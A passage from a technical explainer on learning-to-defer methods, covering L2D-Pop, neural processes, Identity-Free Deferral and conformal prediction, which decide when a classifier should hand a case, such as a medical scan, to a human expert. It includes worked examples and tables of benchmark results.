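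Another approach is to estimate the answers a new expert hasn't given. When a radiologist joins, the hospital already has scans with known diagnoses, but few or none of the newcomer's readings of them. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (2023), Hemmer and colleagues first train a model to represent the images, using only the true labels. They then use a few of the expert's answers to train a second model that predicts how the expert would perform on other images. Finally, they train the deferral system using these predictions in place of the missing answers.

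Mozannar and Sontag's test on CIFAR-10H used a similar shortcut to cut the labels needed from 50,000 to 5,000, though for an average annotator rather than a particular person. The predicted answers add no information about the expert. They let the hospital use a training method that requires an answer for every case, but they also pass on any mistakes in the model of the expert.

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) treats each missing answer as a latent variable, an unknown quantity that is estimated during training. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between using the current model to estimate how likely each possible answer is and updating the model with those probabilities. This keeps the uncertainty about a missing answer instead of treating a single guess as a real reading. The same procedure can limit how many cases each expert receives.

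Both approaches depend on which of the newcomer's readings the hospital has. It could avoid extra labelling by using the newcomer's ordinary work, but that covers only the scans that the old rule defers, so the hospital would have to estimate the newcomer's performance on the rest from other kinds of scan. It could learn more about under-deferral from a few dozen readings chosen to cover every kind of case than from thousands collected under the old rule.

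## Adapting to a new expert from a few example decisions

Tailor and colleagues' method, learning to defer to a population (L2D-Pop), trains one system on the answers of many radiologists. The rejector takes both the scan and a description of the radiologist on duty, so it can apply a different rule to each person. When a locum arrives, the hospital gives the trained system a context set of a few dozen cases with known diagnoses and the locum's readings, which the system uses to adapt to the locum.

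### A rejector with two inputs

L2D-Pop assumes that each expert e is a random draw from an expert population, such as all the radiologists who might work at the hospital. The training experts are a sample from this population, and so is the next person to arrive. The system loss then averages over experts as well as cases, and the best rule is to defer when

P(m = y | x, e) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

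This is the single-expert rule, applied to whoever is on duty.

The alternative is one rule for the average expert, which compares the population's mean accuracy on a case with the classifier's. Write c for the classifier's chance of being right on the case and p_e for expert e's. Knowing who is on duty raises the best achievable accuracy on that case by

gain = mean_e[ max(c, p_e) ] − max(c, mean_e[ p_e ])

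Suppose the classifier is right on 75% of some type of scan, half the radiologists are right on 90% and the other half on 50%. The radiologists' mean is 70%, so the average-expert rule leaves all these scans to the classifier and scores 75%. A rule that adapts to each radiologist defers to the strong half and uses the classifier in place of the weak half, which gives 82.5%. If the two halves scored 90% and 80% instead, both rules would always defer and adapting would gain nothing.

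### Training on many experts at once

For one case and one expert with description ψ_e, the surrogate loss is

−log( exp g_y(x) / Z_e ) − 1{m_e = y} · log( exp g_d(x, ψ_e) / Z_e )

where Z_e = exp g_d(x, ψ_e) + Σ_k exp g_k(x)

Training sums this loss over every expert who answered the case. The only difference from Mozannar and Sontag's single-expert loss is that the deferral score g_d depends on ψ_e. Cases can have different numbers of experts and don't have to share any, so in principle a hospital could train on ordinary records in which one or two people read each scan.

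The loss also avoids a problem of the multi-expert designs, in which every new deferral output shrinks the class outputs. Here each expert has a separate softmax with only one deferral score. If the class scores are log P(y = k | x) and the deferral score is log p_e, every output takes its optimal value for every expert at once. The denominator Z_e is then 1 + p_e, which never exceeds two, however many experts are in the pool.

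Tailor and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent, on the usual assumption that the network can represent any function. The proof also assumes that ψ_e describes the expert completely. A context set describes the expert only partly, because two radiologists of different skill can give the same answers to the same 50 cases. Training then averages the loss over both, so the best deferral score reflects the mean accuracy of all the experts in the population who would have given those answers. The resulting rule is fitted to that group rather than to the individual radiologist, although no rule could do better with the same information.

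The description of an expert could also be a list of facts, such as years in practice, certifications and the quality of past diagnoses. But choosing the right facts takes knowledge of the field, so Tailor and colleagues mainly used context sets of example decisions. They suggest that a radiologist could produce such a set by reading a few old scans as a warm-up before a shift.

### Fine-tuning a rule for the average expert

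The simplest way to use a context set is to continue training on it. The hospital first trains a system for the average expert. On each case, the loss rewards deferral in proportion to the share of experts who were right, with a weight of 0.7 if seven out of ten were right. When a new radiologist arrives, the system takes a few gradient steps on that person's context set, which should move its deferral rule from the average towards the individual.

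The number of steps matters because too few leave the average rule almost unchanged and too many overfit it to the 50 cases. Tailor and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and chose the number that gave the lowest validation loss. They froze the layers that process the image and updated only the final layers of the classifier and rejector. Because this changes the classifier as well as the deferral rule, a hospital using this version would run a slightly different diagnostic model for each radiologist.

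Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) tries to find a starting point from which a few steps work well. It rehearses the fine-tuning during training:

1. For each training expert, it copies the shared rejector and takes a few gradient steps on that expert's context set.
2. It measures how well the adapted rejectors perform on further cases.
3. It adjusts the shared starting point to improve that performance.

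MAML proved hard to combine with deferral. The image networks used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. The original version of MAML computes those averages from the test batch, but a deferral system receives one case at a time. Tailor and colleagues switched to a type of normalisation that needs no batch, which made the classifier less accurate. They also had to choose new settings for traffic signs when the experts were fairly similar, because training was unstable.

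With these changes, MAML sent cases to experts who were more often right than those chosen by ordinary fine-tuning. System accuracy also rose, but mostly because MAML's classifier was better than those of the methods compared with it. Tailor and colleagues reported difficulty balancing the classifier against the rejector and used ordinary fine-tuning in their main experiments. They searched only a small range of settings for MAML, so the results do not rule it out.

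### Encoding the context set in one pass

The other version of L2D-Pop changes no weights when a new expert arrives. It uses a neural process, a network that takes a whole set of examples as input and summarises it:

1. The image network turns each context case into a list of features.
2. A small network combines those features with the true label and the expert's answer to produce 128 numbers for that example.
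3. The system averages these lists over all B examples to get the description ψ.
4. The rejector combines ψ with the features of the current case and outputs the deferral score.

In symbols, ψ = (1/B) · Σ_b γ(x_b, y_b, m_b), where γ is the network that processes one example. Because ψ is an average, it does not depend on the order of the examples. During training, the system receives context sets from many experts and learns which patterns of right and wrong answers predict success on a new case.

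Averaging also gives every example the same weight. If a radiologist is poor overall but excellent at spotting fractures, the few fracture cases in the context set may hardly affect the result. Cross-attention instead weights each example according to the current case, so for a suspected fracture, the description of the radiologist is based mainly on how they did with similar scans.

### How long adaptation takes

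Tailor and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-20, a version of the CIFAR-100 photograph dataset with its 100 categories merged into 20. Training times are for one epoch, and prediction times are for 5,000 cases.

| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average-expert rule | 40 s | 10 s |
| Fine-tuning | 40 s | 248 s |
| Neural process | 149 s | 15 s |
| Neural process with cross-attention | 163 s | 15 s |

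The neural process takes longer to train, but the hospital only has to train it once. On a single consumer graphics card, the 100 epochs used for this dataset take a little over four hours instead of just over one.

Fine-tuning's slow predictions matter less than the table suggests. The test drew a new expert and a new context set for every batch of eight cases, so the system had to adapt 625 times, at about 0.4 seconds each. That delay would be negligible for a hospital that fine-tunes once at the start of a shift, but it would matter for a moderation service that sends each post to whichever of several hundred people is free, unless the service stored an adapted copy of the final layers for each moderator. The timing assumes five fine-tuning steps and excludes the search for the number of steps.

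### Gains in simulation

Tailor and colleagues tested two adaptive rules, fine-tuning and the neural process, on CIFAR-10 photographs, Traffic Signs and HAM10000 skin images. The context sets held 50 cases for CIFAR-10 and Traffic Signs and 140 for HAM10000. The simulated experts were the specialists described earlier, who became more alike as q rose, except that on Traffic Signs each was perfect on five of the 43 types of sign. Ten experts supplied the training answers. For the test, five new experts replaced five of the original ten, and one expert was picked at random for each case.

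Adapting helped most with the most specialised experts, and for them the neural process gained more than fine-tuning did on all three datasets. The experts were also right more often on the cases they received than under the average-expert rule, which indicates that the system was matching cases to the expert.

This result was weaker when the system could defer only a limited number of cases. Fine-tuning stayed competitive with the average-expert rule over a range of limits. On Traffic Signs and HAM10000, the neural process stayed competitive only when the experts were most specialised. With more similar experts, its accuracy depended more on the limit. A hospital that limits its radiologists' time could therefore lose the benefit of the more elaborate neural process.

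The CIFAR-20 experiment tested whether cross-attention could identify skills more specific than the labels. Each expert reliably recognised 12 of the original 100 categories, three in each of four groups, but the context set included only the group labels. The system had to compare the images themselves to tell which kinds of image within a group the expert knew. It had 100 context cases, about one for each original category. Cross-attention did better than plain averaging and much better than fine-tuning.

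Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen later ran the same methods with context sets of 50 and different simulated experts (*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, 2025). On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, each expert knew eight of the ten categories perfectly and was always wrong on the other two. On traffic signs, each knew 34 of the 43 types. The table gives system accuracy.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | Average-expert rule | Fine-tuning | Neural process | With cross-attention |
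|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 89.1% | 88.8% |
| Traffic signs | 74.8% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement over the classifier alone came from deferring to an expert at all. Using a neural process to adapt to the individual expert added between 1.4 and 3.3 points over the average-expert rule. Fine-tuning added nothing on CIFAR-10, and cross-attention made no real difference anywhere, probably because these experts' skills followed the category labels exactly, so there was no finer pattern to learn.

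Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a small, weak network as the CIFAR-10 classifier, because a strong one would classify nearly every image correctly and leave little reason to defer. The size of the gains depends on that choice.

They also varied how many CIFAR-10 categories each expert knew. These figures are the change in system accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the classifier alone.

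| Categories known | Average-expert rule | Fine-tuning | Neural process | With cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11.8 | −12.3 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | −3.8 | −4.1 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| 8 | +9.3 | +9.4 | +12.9 | +12.7 |

Adaptation helped most with weak experts, where the neural process avoided nearly all of the harm the average-expert rule caused. But with experts who knew only two categories, every method did worse than never deferring. An ideal rule would never do worse, because it could keep every case for the classifier. Either the systems still deferred too often to experts whose context sets showed them failing on most cases, or training with such experts harmed the classifier. A hospital should compare any adapted rule with the classifier alone before relying on it.

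### How new the new experts were

Half of the test experts in Tailor and colleagues' main experiments had also supplied training answers, and the reported accuracy is averaged over both halves. Accuracy for the experts who were new to the system could be lower than that average.

The replacements may not have been very new either. Because each expert is perfect on one category, there are only ten possible patterns of skill on CIFAR-10 and seven on HAM10000. If the simulation drew each training expert's category independently, a newcomer would match at least one training expert about 65% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 79% on HAM10000. Counting the five experts who stayed, more than 80% of the test cases on either dataset would go to an expert whose pattern had appeared in training, so a system could do well by learning to recognise a handful of types.

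Traffic Signs is a better test because there are nearly a million ways to choose five signs out of 43. But if all the signs were equally common, a random set of 50 context cases would miss about 13 of them.

Ramgolam and colleagues likewise tested on five experts from training and five new ones. They report that the results held for both groups but give only combined accuracies. Each expert knew eight of the same ten categories, so any two had at least six in common, and the new experts therefore also resembled those from training.

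The tests also averaged over context sets. Tailor and colleagues drew a new set for every test case, so an unrepresentative one affected only one decision. A radiologist who reads 50 warm-up scans will have one context set for the whole shift. If it includes unusually many errors on one type of scan, the system will misjudge every scan of that type until someone replaces the set. Average accuracy would be about the same, but some shifts would go considerably worse than others.

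Ten training experts are also a small sample for learning how a whole population varies. Simulations can easily generate more. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which uses L2D-Pop for comparison, trained it on 16 newly generated experts in every epoch, but a hospital department may not have 16 radiologists in total. The consistency proof covers only new experts from the same population as the training experts, and L2D-Pop can fail on people whose pattern of skill is unfamiliar.

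### The labels that the population must supply

With a context set, a new expert has far less to label, but someone must still label the data for the original training. If ten experts each labeled all 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they would give 450,000 answers, which would take 7,500 hours at one minute each. The loss can handle missing answers, so a hospital could start with fewer than a full set, but the main experiments do not show how accuracy falls as more answers are missing.

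Ramgolam and colleagues tried to reduce the number of answers needed from each expert. They trained a model to predict, from an expert's context set and a new image, whether that expert would be right. They also trained it on images that no expert had read. When the model was confident about one of these images, they trained it to give the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. They then used the model to fill in every missing answer and trained L2D-Pop on the result. With about 50 real answers per expert, the system performed nearly as well as one trained on complete answers.

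The saving depends on experts behaving consistently. Ramgolam and colleagues say that the starting answers must be clean, meaning that an expert is always right or always wrong on a given type of case. Their simulated experts were designed to behave this way. A radiologist who catches 80% of small fractures doesn't, so 50 answers from that radiologist would probably be less useful.

### Tests with real annotators

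Tests of these methods have only recently used answers from real people. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (ICLR 2026) used annotators from ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs in 16 categories with added noise that makes them harder to recognise. The paper introduces a method for unfamiliar experts and compares it with L2D-Pop.

Wizwand's benchmark listing *Learning to Defer on ImageNet-16H ID* gives scores for annotators from the training population. According to *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, PaperNotes' summary of the conference paper, each score is the system's accuracy averaged over a range of limits on deferral. The listing includes two versions of L2D-Pop, one that uses a fixed description of each expert and one that uses a description that depends on the current case.

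| Noise level | Multi-expert system | L2D-Pop, fixed description | L2D-Pop, case-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 66 | 75 | 72 |
| 110 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| 125 | 54 | 62 | 59 |

L2D-Pop beat the multi-expert system by five to nine points in system accuracy, but the accuracy of the humans on deferred cases differed much less. At noise level 95 human accuracy was 92% with the fixed description and 90% with the other two systems, and at the higher levels the gap was one to three points. Most of the difference in system accuracy must therefore come from the cases the classifier kept. A multi-expert system can underfit as its pool grows, and a weaker classifier would produce this pattern even if L2D-Pop adapted little to each annotator. A comparison with the average-expert rule would separate the two explanations, but Wizwand lists no score for that rule.

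The case-dependent version did slightly worse than the fixed one at every noise level, the opposite of the CIFAR-20 result. Noise may make it harder to find context images that resemble the current one. The gaps are one to three points and have no margins of error, so the safest reading is that cross-attention has not yet been shown to help with real annotators.

Other experiments with real answers don't test adaptation to an individual. For example, Dang and colleagues pooled the CIFAR-10H workers into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors to give the groups different strengths.

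### How large the context set must be

Tailor and colleagues advise making the context set as large as possible without overburdening the expert. They used only one size for each dataset, so their experiments do not show how the set's size affects accuracy.

Fifty cases spread evenly over ten categories leave five per category. If an expert is right 80% of the time, an estimate of that accuracy from five cases has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The standard error falls to 9 points with 20 cases per category, the average that HAM10000's context sets allow. Reducing it to 5 points would take 64 cases per category, or 640 across ten categories.

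Whether five cases are enough depends on how distinctive the expert is. The most specialised CIFAR-10 experts were right only 19% of the time outside their own category. Such an expert would get five out of five in any given other category only about once in 4,000 tries, so the system can identify their specialty almost at once. At q = 0.8, an expert is right 82% of the time outside their own category and would, on average, also get five out of five in about three of the other nine. Mistaking one of those for the expert's own category does less harm, but only because the expert's real accuracy hardly differs between them.

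The conference paper includes a formal version of this calculation, which PaperNotes reproduces. To find an expert's best category out of K by counting right answers, with a chance of error of at most δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ½ · ln(2K/δ) · (2/Δ)²

cases per category, where Δ is the gap in accuracy between the best category and the next. With ten categories, a 5% chance of error and a gap of 20 points, that is 300 cases per category. For the extreme specialists, whose gap is 81 points, it is 19. The bound is cautious, and smaller sets will often do.

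L2D-Pop can also work with a smaller context set because it combines the set with what it has learned about the population. Suppose radiologists' accuracy on one type of scan follows a beta distribution with a mean of 80% and as much weight as ten observed readings. If a newcomer gets three out of five right, the best estimate of their accuracy is (8 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 73%, instead of the raw 60%. With two right, it is 67%. Using the population makes the estimate less sensitive to each reading, but if the classifier is right on 70% of these scans, one warm-up reading still determines whether the system defers all of them.

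Reading 50 warm-up scans at one minute each would take 8% of a locum's ten-hour shift, and reading 140 would take 23%. It may be better to choose the scans carefully than to add more. Types of scan on which the classifier is nearly always right need few examples, since no radiologist is likely to do much better. The most useful examples are of types on which some radiologists beat the classifier and others don't.

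### How recent it must be

Tailor and colleagues recommend recent examples, but their method cannot give those examples more weight. The neural process treats the context set as an unordered collection, so a reading from last year counts as much as one from this morning. Cross-attention adjusts the weights by how similar the cases are, regardless of when the expert read them.

An expert's skill can change so quickly that a context set collected in the morning is out of date by lunch. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine annotators in CIFAR-10H who passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points from the first half of a single session to the second.

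A hospital could keep the context set current by replacing old readings with new ones as their diagnoses are confirmed. If the system handles 100 scans a day and defers 30, it would collect 50 new readings in under two days. That is fast enough to track a slow decline in one radiologist's skill, but not fatigue within a shift. The hospital would still need to add some warm-up cases of the types that the deferral rule leaves to the AI.

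## Experts unlike any seen in training

An up-to-date context set helps only if the rejector responds to it correctly. L2D-Pop learns how to respond from its training experts, so it can fail with an out-of-distribution expert, one whose pattern of skill differs from that of every training expert. Strong and colleagues traced these failures to how the rejector receives information about each class, and designed a rejector that never learns which class is which.

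Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer (EA-L2D) and Identity-Free Deferral (IFD) are names used in successive versions of one preprint by the same five authors, so their results do not independently confirm each other. The February and May 2025 versions call the method EA-L2D. The third version, retitled *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, calls it IFD and became a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. The May 2025 version already had the skill profiles, the rejector without class names and a proof of invariance. The conference version gives more attention to why L2D-Pop fails.

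### The identity shortcut

L2D-Pop's encoder gives every class a fixed position. With seven classes, it can represent class 2 as the list 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Each position has its own weights in the network, so the weights for position 6 learn only from examples of class 6. If no training expert was good at class 6, nothing in training links a good record on that class to a higher deferral score.

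In an invented example, the seven classes are equally common and the classifier is right on 80% of cases in each. Every training expert is right on 95% of cases in classes 1 to 3 and 60% in the others. The best rule in training is then to defer on classes 1 to 3, which gives a system accuracy of 86.4%. The rejector can learn this rule without comparing an expert's skill with the classifier's confidence.

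Now a new expert arrives who is right on 95% of cases in classes 5 to 7 and 60% in the rest. The shortcut doesn't use the evidence of this in the context set, so it still defers classes 1 to 3, and system accuracy falls to 71.4%, below the classifier's 80%. A rejector that compared the expert's skill with the classifier's confidence would defer classes 5 to 7 and score 86.4% again.

Training with a more varied group of experts would make the model less likely to learn the shortcut. The CIFAR-10 tests of L2D-Pop were unlikely to reveal the shortcut, because most of the test experts matched a pattern of skill that had appeared in training.

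### A skill profile for each expert

EA-L2D replaces L2D-Pop's learned description of an expert with a skill profile based on counts. For each class k, it counts the context cases of that class, n_k, and how many of them the expert got right, t_k. It uses a beta distribution to represent the uncertainty about the expert's accuracy on that class.

A distribution written Beta(α, β) works like a record of α right answers and β wrong ones. The system starts from a prior, which sets α and β before it sees any of the expert's answers, and adds the counts:

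Beta(α + t_k, β + n_k − t_k)

The mean μ_k is the first number divided by the sum of the two numbers. The variance is μ_k(1 − μ_k) divided by one more than that sum.

Suppose a dermatologist's context set includes eight melanomas, and the dermatologist got six right. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every accuracy as equally likely. Updating it on these eight cases gives Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14. If the classifier is 75% sure that a new lesion is a melanoma, comparing its 0.75 with the dermatologist's 0.70 favours keeping the case over deferring.

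The comparison is close. The dermatologist's raw success rate on melanomas, six out of eight, would have tied with the classifier's 0.75, and the beta distribution gives a 40% chance that the dermatologist's true accuracy is higher than that.

If the prior is accurate, this uncertainty doesn't affect the best decision on a single case, because the chance that the dermatologist is right about the next melanoma is the mean. The variance is still useful because it indicates how much evidence the mean is based on. In a population where most dermatologists score 90%, a mean of 0.70 from eight cases is probably too low, but the same mean from 200 cases is probably about right. A rejector that receives both the mean and the variance can learn to adjust for this.

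Comparing 0.70 with 0.75 also leaves out the chance that the lesion is something else. If the dermatologist's accuracy depends only on the true class, the chance of a right answer on this lesion is

P(m = y | x, e) = Σ_k P(y = k | x) · μ_k

Suppose the classifier gives the remaining 25% to an ordinary mole, and the dermatologist got all 18 moles in the context set right, which gives a mean of 0.95. The dermatologist's chance of being right is then 0.75 · 0.70 + 0.25 · 0.95, or about 0.76. This is slightly higher than the classifier's 0.75, so deferring is narrowly better.

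### A rejector without class names

The rejector needs some of this information about the second class, but it must not learn which class it is. According to PaperNotes' summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, IFD picks out two classes by their role in the current case: the classifier's top-ranked class, and the class on which the expert has the highest estimated skill. The rejector receives six numbers about them. For the lesion above, assuming that moles are the dermatologist's best class, they are:

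| Input to the rejector | Value |
|---|---|
| Classifier's probability for its top class | 0.75 |
| Classifier's probability for the expert's best class | 0.25 |
| Expert's mean skill on the classifier's top class | 0.70 |
| Variance of that skill | 0.019 |
| Expert's mean skill on the expert's best class | 0.95 |
| Variance of that skill | 0.002 |

A small network turns these numbers into a deferral score, which the system compares with the class scores as before. If several experts are available, a deferred case goes to the one with the highest deferral score.

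The six numbers can include all the formula's inputs when only two classes are plausible, as here, but may not when there are more. If the lesion could be any of four conditions, the rejector has no information about the dermatologist's skill on conditions other than the classifier's top class and the one the dermatologist diagnoses best.

### What the invariance proof covers

The proof concerns reordering the classes in the classifier's outputs, the true labels and the expert's answers together. If melanoma moves from position 2 to position 6 in all three, no probability changes, so the optimal deferral rule makes the same decision as before. IFD also has this property, because the two roles move with their classes and the six numbers and the deferral score stay the same. The conference paper also proves that L2D-Pop's encoder generally lacks this property, which leaves it vulnerable when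 an expert's strengths move to different classes while the classifier stays the same.

In the seven-class example, the new expert is as good at class 6 as the training experts were at class 2. If the classifier's probabilities also match, the rejector receives the same six numbers for a class 6 case as it did for a class 2 case in training, so it assigns the same deferral score. IFD therefore cannot learn a rule based on class names, such as "defer on classes 1 to 3".

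However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the score is right. If every training expert was at least 90% accurate on their best class, the rejector has had no examples of an expert whose best is 60%, and it could respond poorly to one. IFD therefore handles experts with strengths in unfamiliar classes better than experts with unfamiliar levels of skill. Shifts in which only some classes change places are also an open problem, according to PaperNotes.

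Removing the class names leads to worse deferral decisions when the classifier's confidence is unreliable. Suppose the classifier's predictions at 75% confidence are right 75% of the time on moles but only 60% of the time on a rare cancer. A rejector given the class could learn to defer the suspected cancers more readily. IFD's rejector receives 0.75 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

### Training from context sets alone

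L2D-Pop's standard training uses each expert's answer to every training case. IFD uses only the experts' context sets, plus the true labels of the other cases. For Blood Cells, a collection of microscope images, IFD needs 120 answers per expert instead of 11,959. At one minute per image, each training expert would spend two hours labelling instead of 199.

To do without the missing answers, IFD estimates from the profile when deferral deserves a reward. Write b for the class on which the expert has the highest estimated skill. PaperNotes gives the loss on one case as

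−log q_y − w · 1{y = b} · log q_d

where w = μ_b − κσ_b, or zero if that is negative

The weight w is a cautious estimate of the expert's skill, and κ sets how much to subtract for uncertainty. With κ = 1, the dermatologist's 18 correctly diagnosed moles give a weight of 0.90 instead of 0.95. A shorter record gives a lower weight, so the system is less likely to defer.

If this formula is correct, a system at the loss's ideal minimum never defers. Averaged over the possible true labels, the loss gives deferral a total weight of w · P(y = b | x). As with Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the ideal outputs are proportional to the weights. Since w is below one and class b can't be more probable than the most probable class, the deferral output is never the largest. For example, if the classifier is 55% sure that a lesion is a mole, the deferral weight is 0.90 · 0.55, or about 0.50, and the system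 keeps the case even though the dermatologist is right on about 95% of moles.

Lowering the threshold for deferral would only partly solve this. Whenever the classifier's top class is also the expert's best class, the deferral output is ideally 0.90 times the output for that class, whether the classifier's confidence is 55% or 99%. A lower threshold would therefore defer the easy moles along with the hard ones.

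A trained network may not reach this ideal minimum, and deferring every case in a specialist's best class can be a reasonable policy. The published scores average over a range of limits on deferral, so they don't depend on the default threshold, but a hospital would still have to choose a threshold using its own data. The formula may also explain why removing the allowance for uncertainty led to over-deferral in one of the paper's experiments. If w were fixed at one, the ideal outputs would tie on every case that the classifier assigned to the expert's best class, and the system would defer all of them.

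### Results with simulated experts

Strong and colleagues tested EA-L2D on HAM10000 skin lesions, Blood Cells, Retinal OCT (cross-sectional scans of the retina) and Liver Tumours. They report that across these datasets it clearly outperformed earlier methods with unseen experts and did at least as well as those methods with experts seen in training. The largest relative improvement was 28%.

The 28% improvement is relative, and it is the best result from any of the comparisons. If an earlier method scored 60%, for example, a 28% relative improvement would raise the score by about 17 percentage points, to about 77%.

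The conference paper kept the HAM10000, Blood Cells and Liver Tumours datasets but used new simulated experts meant to be more realistic. "Stable specialists" had fairly even skills across classes, while "variable specialists" were much more accurate on some classes than on others. All methods performed about equally well with the stable specialists. The table gives system accuracy with the variable specialists, averaged over the different limits on deferral. Experts "from the population" were also new to the system, but their skills followed the same pattern as those of the training experts.

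| Dataset | Test experts | IFD | L2D-Pop, fixed description | L2D-Pop, case-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | From the population | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| HAM10000 | Out-of-distribution | 77% | 73% | 73% |
| Blood Cells | From the population | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| Blood Cells | Out-of-distribution | 80% | 74% | 74% |

IFD's lead over the better version of L2D-Pop doubled when the experts were out-of-distribution, from two points to four on HAM10000 and from three to six on Blood Cells. This is what one would expect if L2D-Pop had learned a shortcut. But IFD also lost three points on HAM10000, while L2D-Pop lost five, so part of L2D-Pop's drop may be unrelated to class names. The unfamiliar experts may have added less to the classifier.

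The largest gain in the table, from 74% to 80% on Blood Cells, is a relative improvement of about 8%, well below the 28% reported for EA-L2D. The methods hardly differed with the stable specialists, so the size of the advantage depends on how researchers simulate the experts.

Wizwand's page on *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* lists the method's best scores as 86% on HAM10000 and 89% on Blood Cells, both for experts from the population and for out-of-distribution experts. On Liver Tumours, the best score with experts from the population is 88%. These scores probably come from the stable specialists.

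In another experiment, which added noise to the input images, IFD outperformed the other methods at every noise level for both kinds of expert. L2D-Pop has to process the corrupted context images again to describe the expert, while IFD's profile depends only on which answers were right.

### Results with real annotators

The tests on ImageNet-16H used answers from real people. The first column of scores below comes from the same Wizwand listing as L2D-Pop's earlier results with annotators from the training population. The other columns come from Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*, which covers out-of-distribution annotators. All scores are system accuracies, averaged as before.

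| Noise level | IFD, from the population | IFD, out-of-distribution | L2D-Pop, fixed, out-of-distribution | L2D-Pop, case-dependent, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 76% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| 110 | 72% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| 125 | 64% | 66% | 63% | 61% |

IFD did best throughout, and its lead was about the same whether or not the annotators came from the familiar population. At the three noise levels, it beat the better version of L2D-Pop by one, three and two points with familiar annotators, and by two, three and three points with unfamiliar ones. L2D-Pop's scores differed by at most two points between the two groups, and at the highest noise level both versions did slightly better with the unfamiliar annotators.

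These results give little sign that a shortcut was harming L2D-Pop. People may find the same noisy photographs difficult. If so, an out-of-distribution annotator would differ much less from the training population than a simulated specialist does. The evidence that IFD works better with unfamiliar patterns of skill therefore comes mainly from simulation. With real annotators, IFD shows a small, more general advantage.

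At least part of that advantage seems to come from better deferral. At noise level 125, out-of-distribution annotators were right on 74% of the cases IFD sent them, compared with 68% and 67% for the two versions of L2D-Pop. With annotators from the population, the figures were 69%, 66% and 64%. But at noise level 95, the case-dependent version of L2D-Pop matched IFD at 91% with out-of-distribution annotators. The listings include no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

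### Where a skill profile can mislead

The profile assumes that an expert is equally good at every case within a class. Suppose a radiologist catches 95% of large fractures and 45% of small ones, and the two are equally common. The profile gives an accuracy of 70%. If the classifier is 75% sure of every fracture, the profile favours leaving both kinds to the classifier, although the radiologist is much better at the large ones. Methods based on confusion matrices wouldn't help, because they only add which wrong labels an expert tends to give.

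The conference paper argues that in medical imaging, experts differ mainly in which classes they are good at. Its simulated experts did vary within classes, which should have helped the case-dependent version of L2D-Pop, so PaperNotes concludes that the comparison was, if anything, unfair to IFD. But in the results above, the case-dependent version never beat the fixed one by more than a point, so L2D-Pop gained little from whatever variation there was. The experiments don't show how IFD would perform with experts whose skill varies widely within a class.

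A context set may also contain too few examples of a rare class to show how well the expert handles it. HAM10000 contains only 115 dermatofibromas, a type of benign skin growth, among 10,015 images. A random context set of 140 cases would contain one or two on average, and about one set in five would contain none. With no examples, the expert's profile for that class is just the prior. With two examples, both answered correctly, and a uniform prior, the posterior mean of the expert's accuracy is only 0.75.

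IFD therefore tends to choose a common class as the expert's best. A dermatologist who is perfect on both moles and dermatofibromas might have a mean estimated accuracy of 0.95 on moles, from 18 cases, and 0.75 on dermatofibromas, from two. A uniform prior starts from an expected accuracy of 50%, so it also underrates most competent professionals when there are few examples. As a result, IFD could defer too little on rare conditions, where the classifier has also had the fewest training examples.

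A better prior can help, and the hospital could base it on the records of similar experts or, as IFD allows, on the new expert's own estimate of their accuracy on each class. Suppose the dermatologist claims 90% accuracy on melanomas and the hospital gives the claim as much weight as ten observed cases, which makes the prior Beta(9, 1). Six right answers out of eight then give Beta(15, 3), with a mean of 0.83 instead of 0.70. This is higher than the classifier's 0.75, which now favours deferring.

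If the dermatologist's true accuracy is 60%, that decision is wrong. The context set would need, on average, more than ten melanomas to bring the mean below 0.75, and more than fifty if the hospital had given the claim the weight of fifty cases. For a class with only one or two context cases, the system would rely almost entirely on the dermatologist's own estimate.

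## Choosing experts without training a deferral model

IFD still requires training a network that turns an expert's skill profile into a deferral score. Bary and colleagues train only the classifier. Their method uses a statistical procedure called conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for each case. The classifier answers if only one label remains, and if several remain, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. When an expert joins or leaves, the hospital adds or deletes that expert's record of past answers.

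### From probabilities to a set of labels

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true one with probability 1 − α, where the user chooses α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the simplest version. It needs a calibration set of n labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training:

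1. For each calibration case, compute a score equal to one minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, put every label with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

With 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 451st smallest score. If q is 0.8, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier assigns a photograph probabilities of 55% for cat and 35% for dog, the set is {cat, dog}. If it assigns 90% to cat, the set is {cat}.

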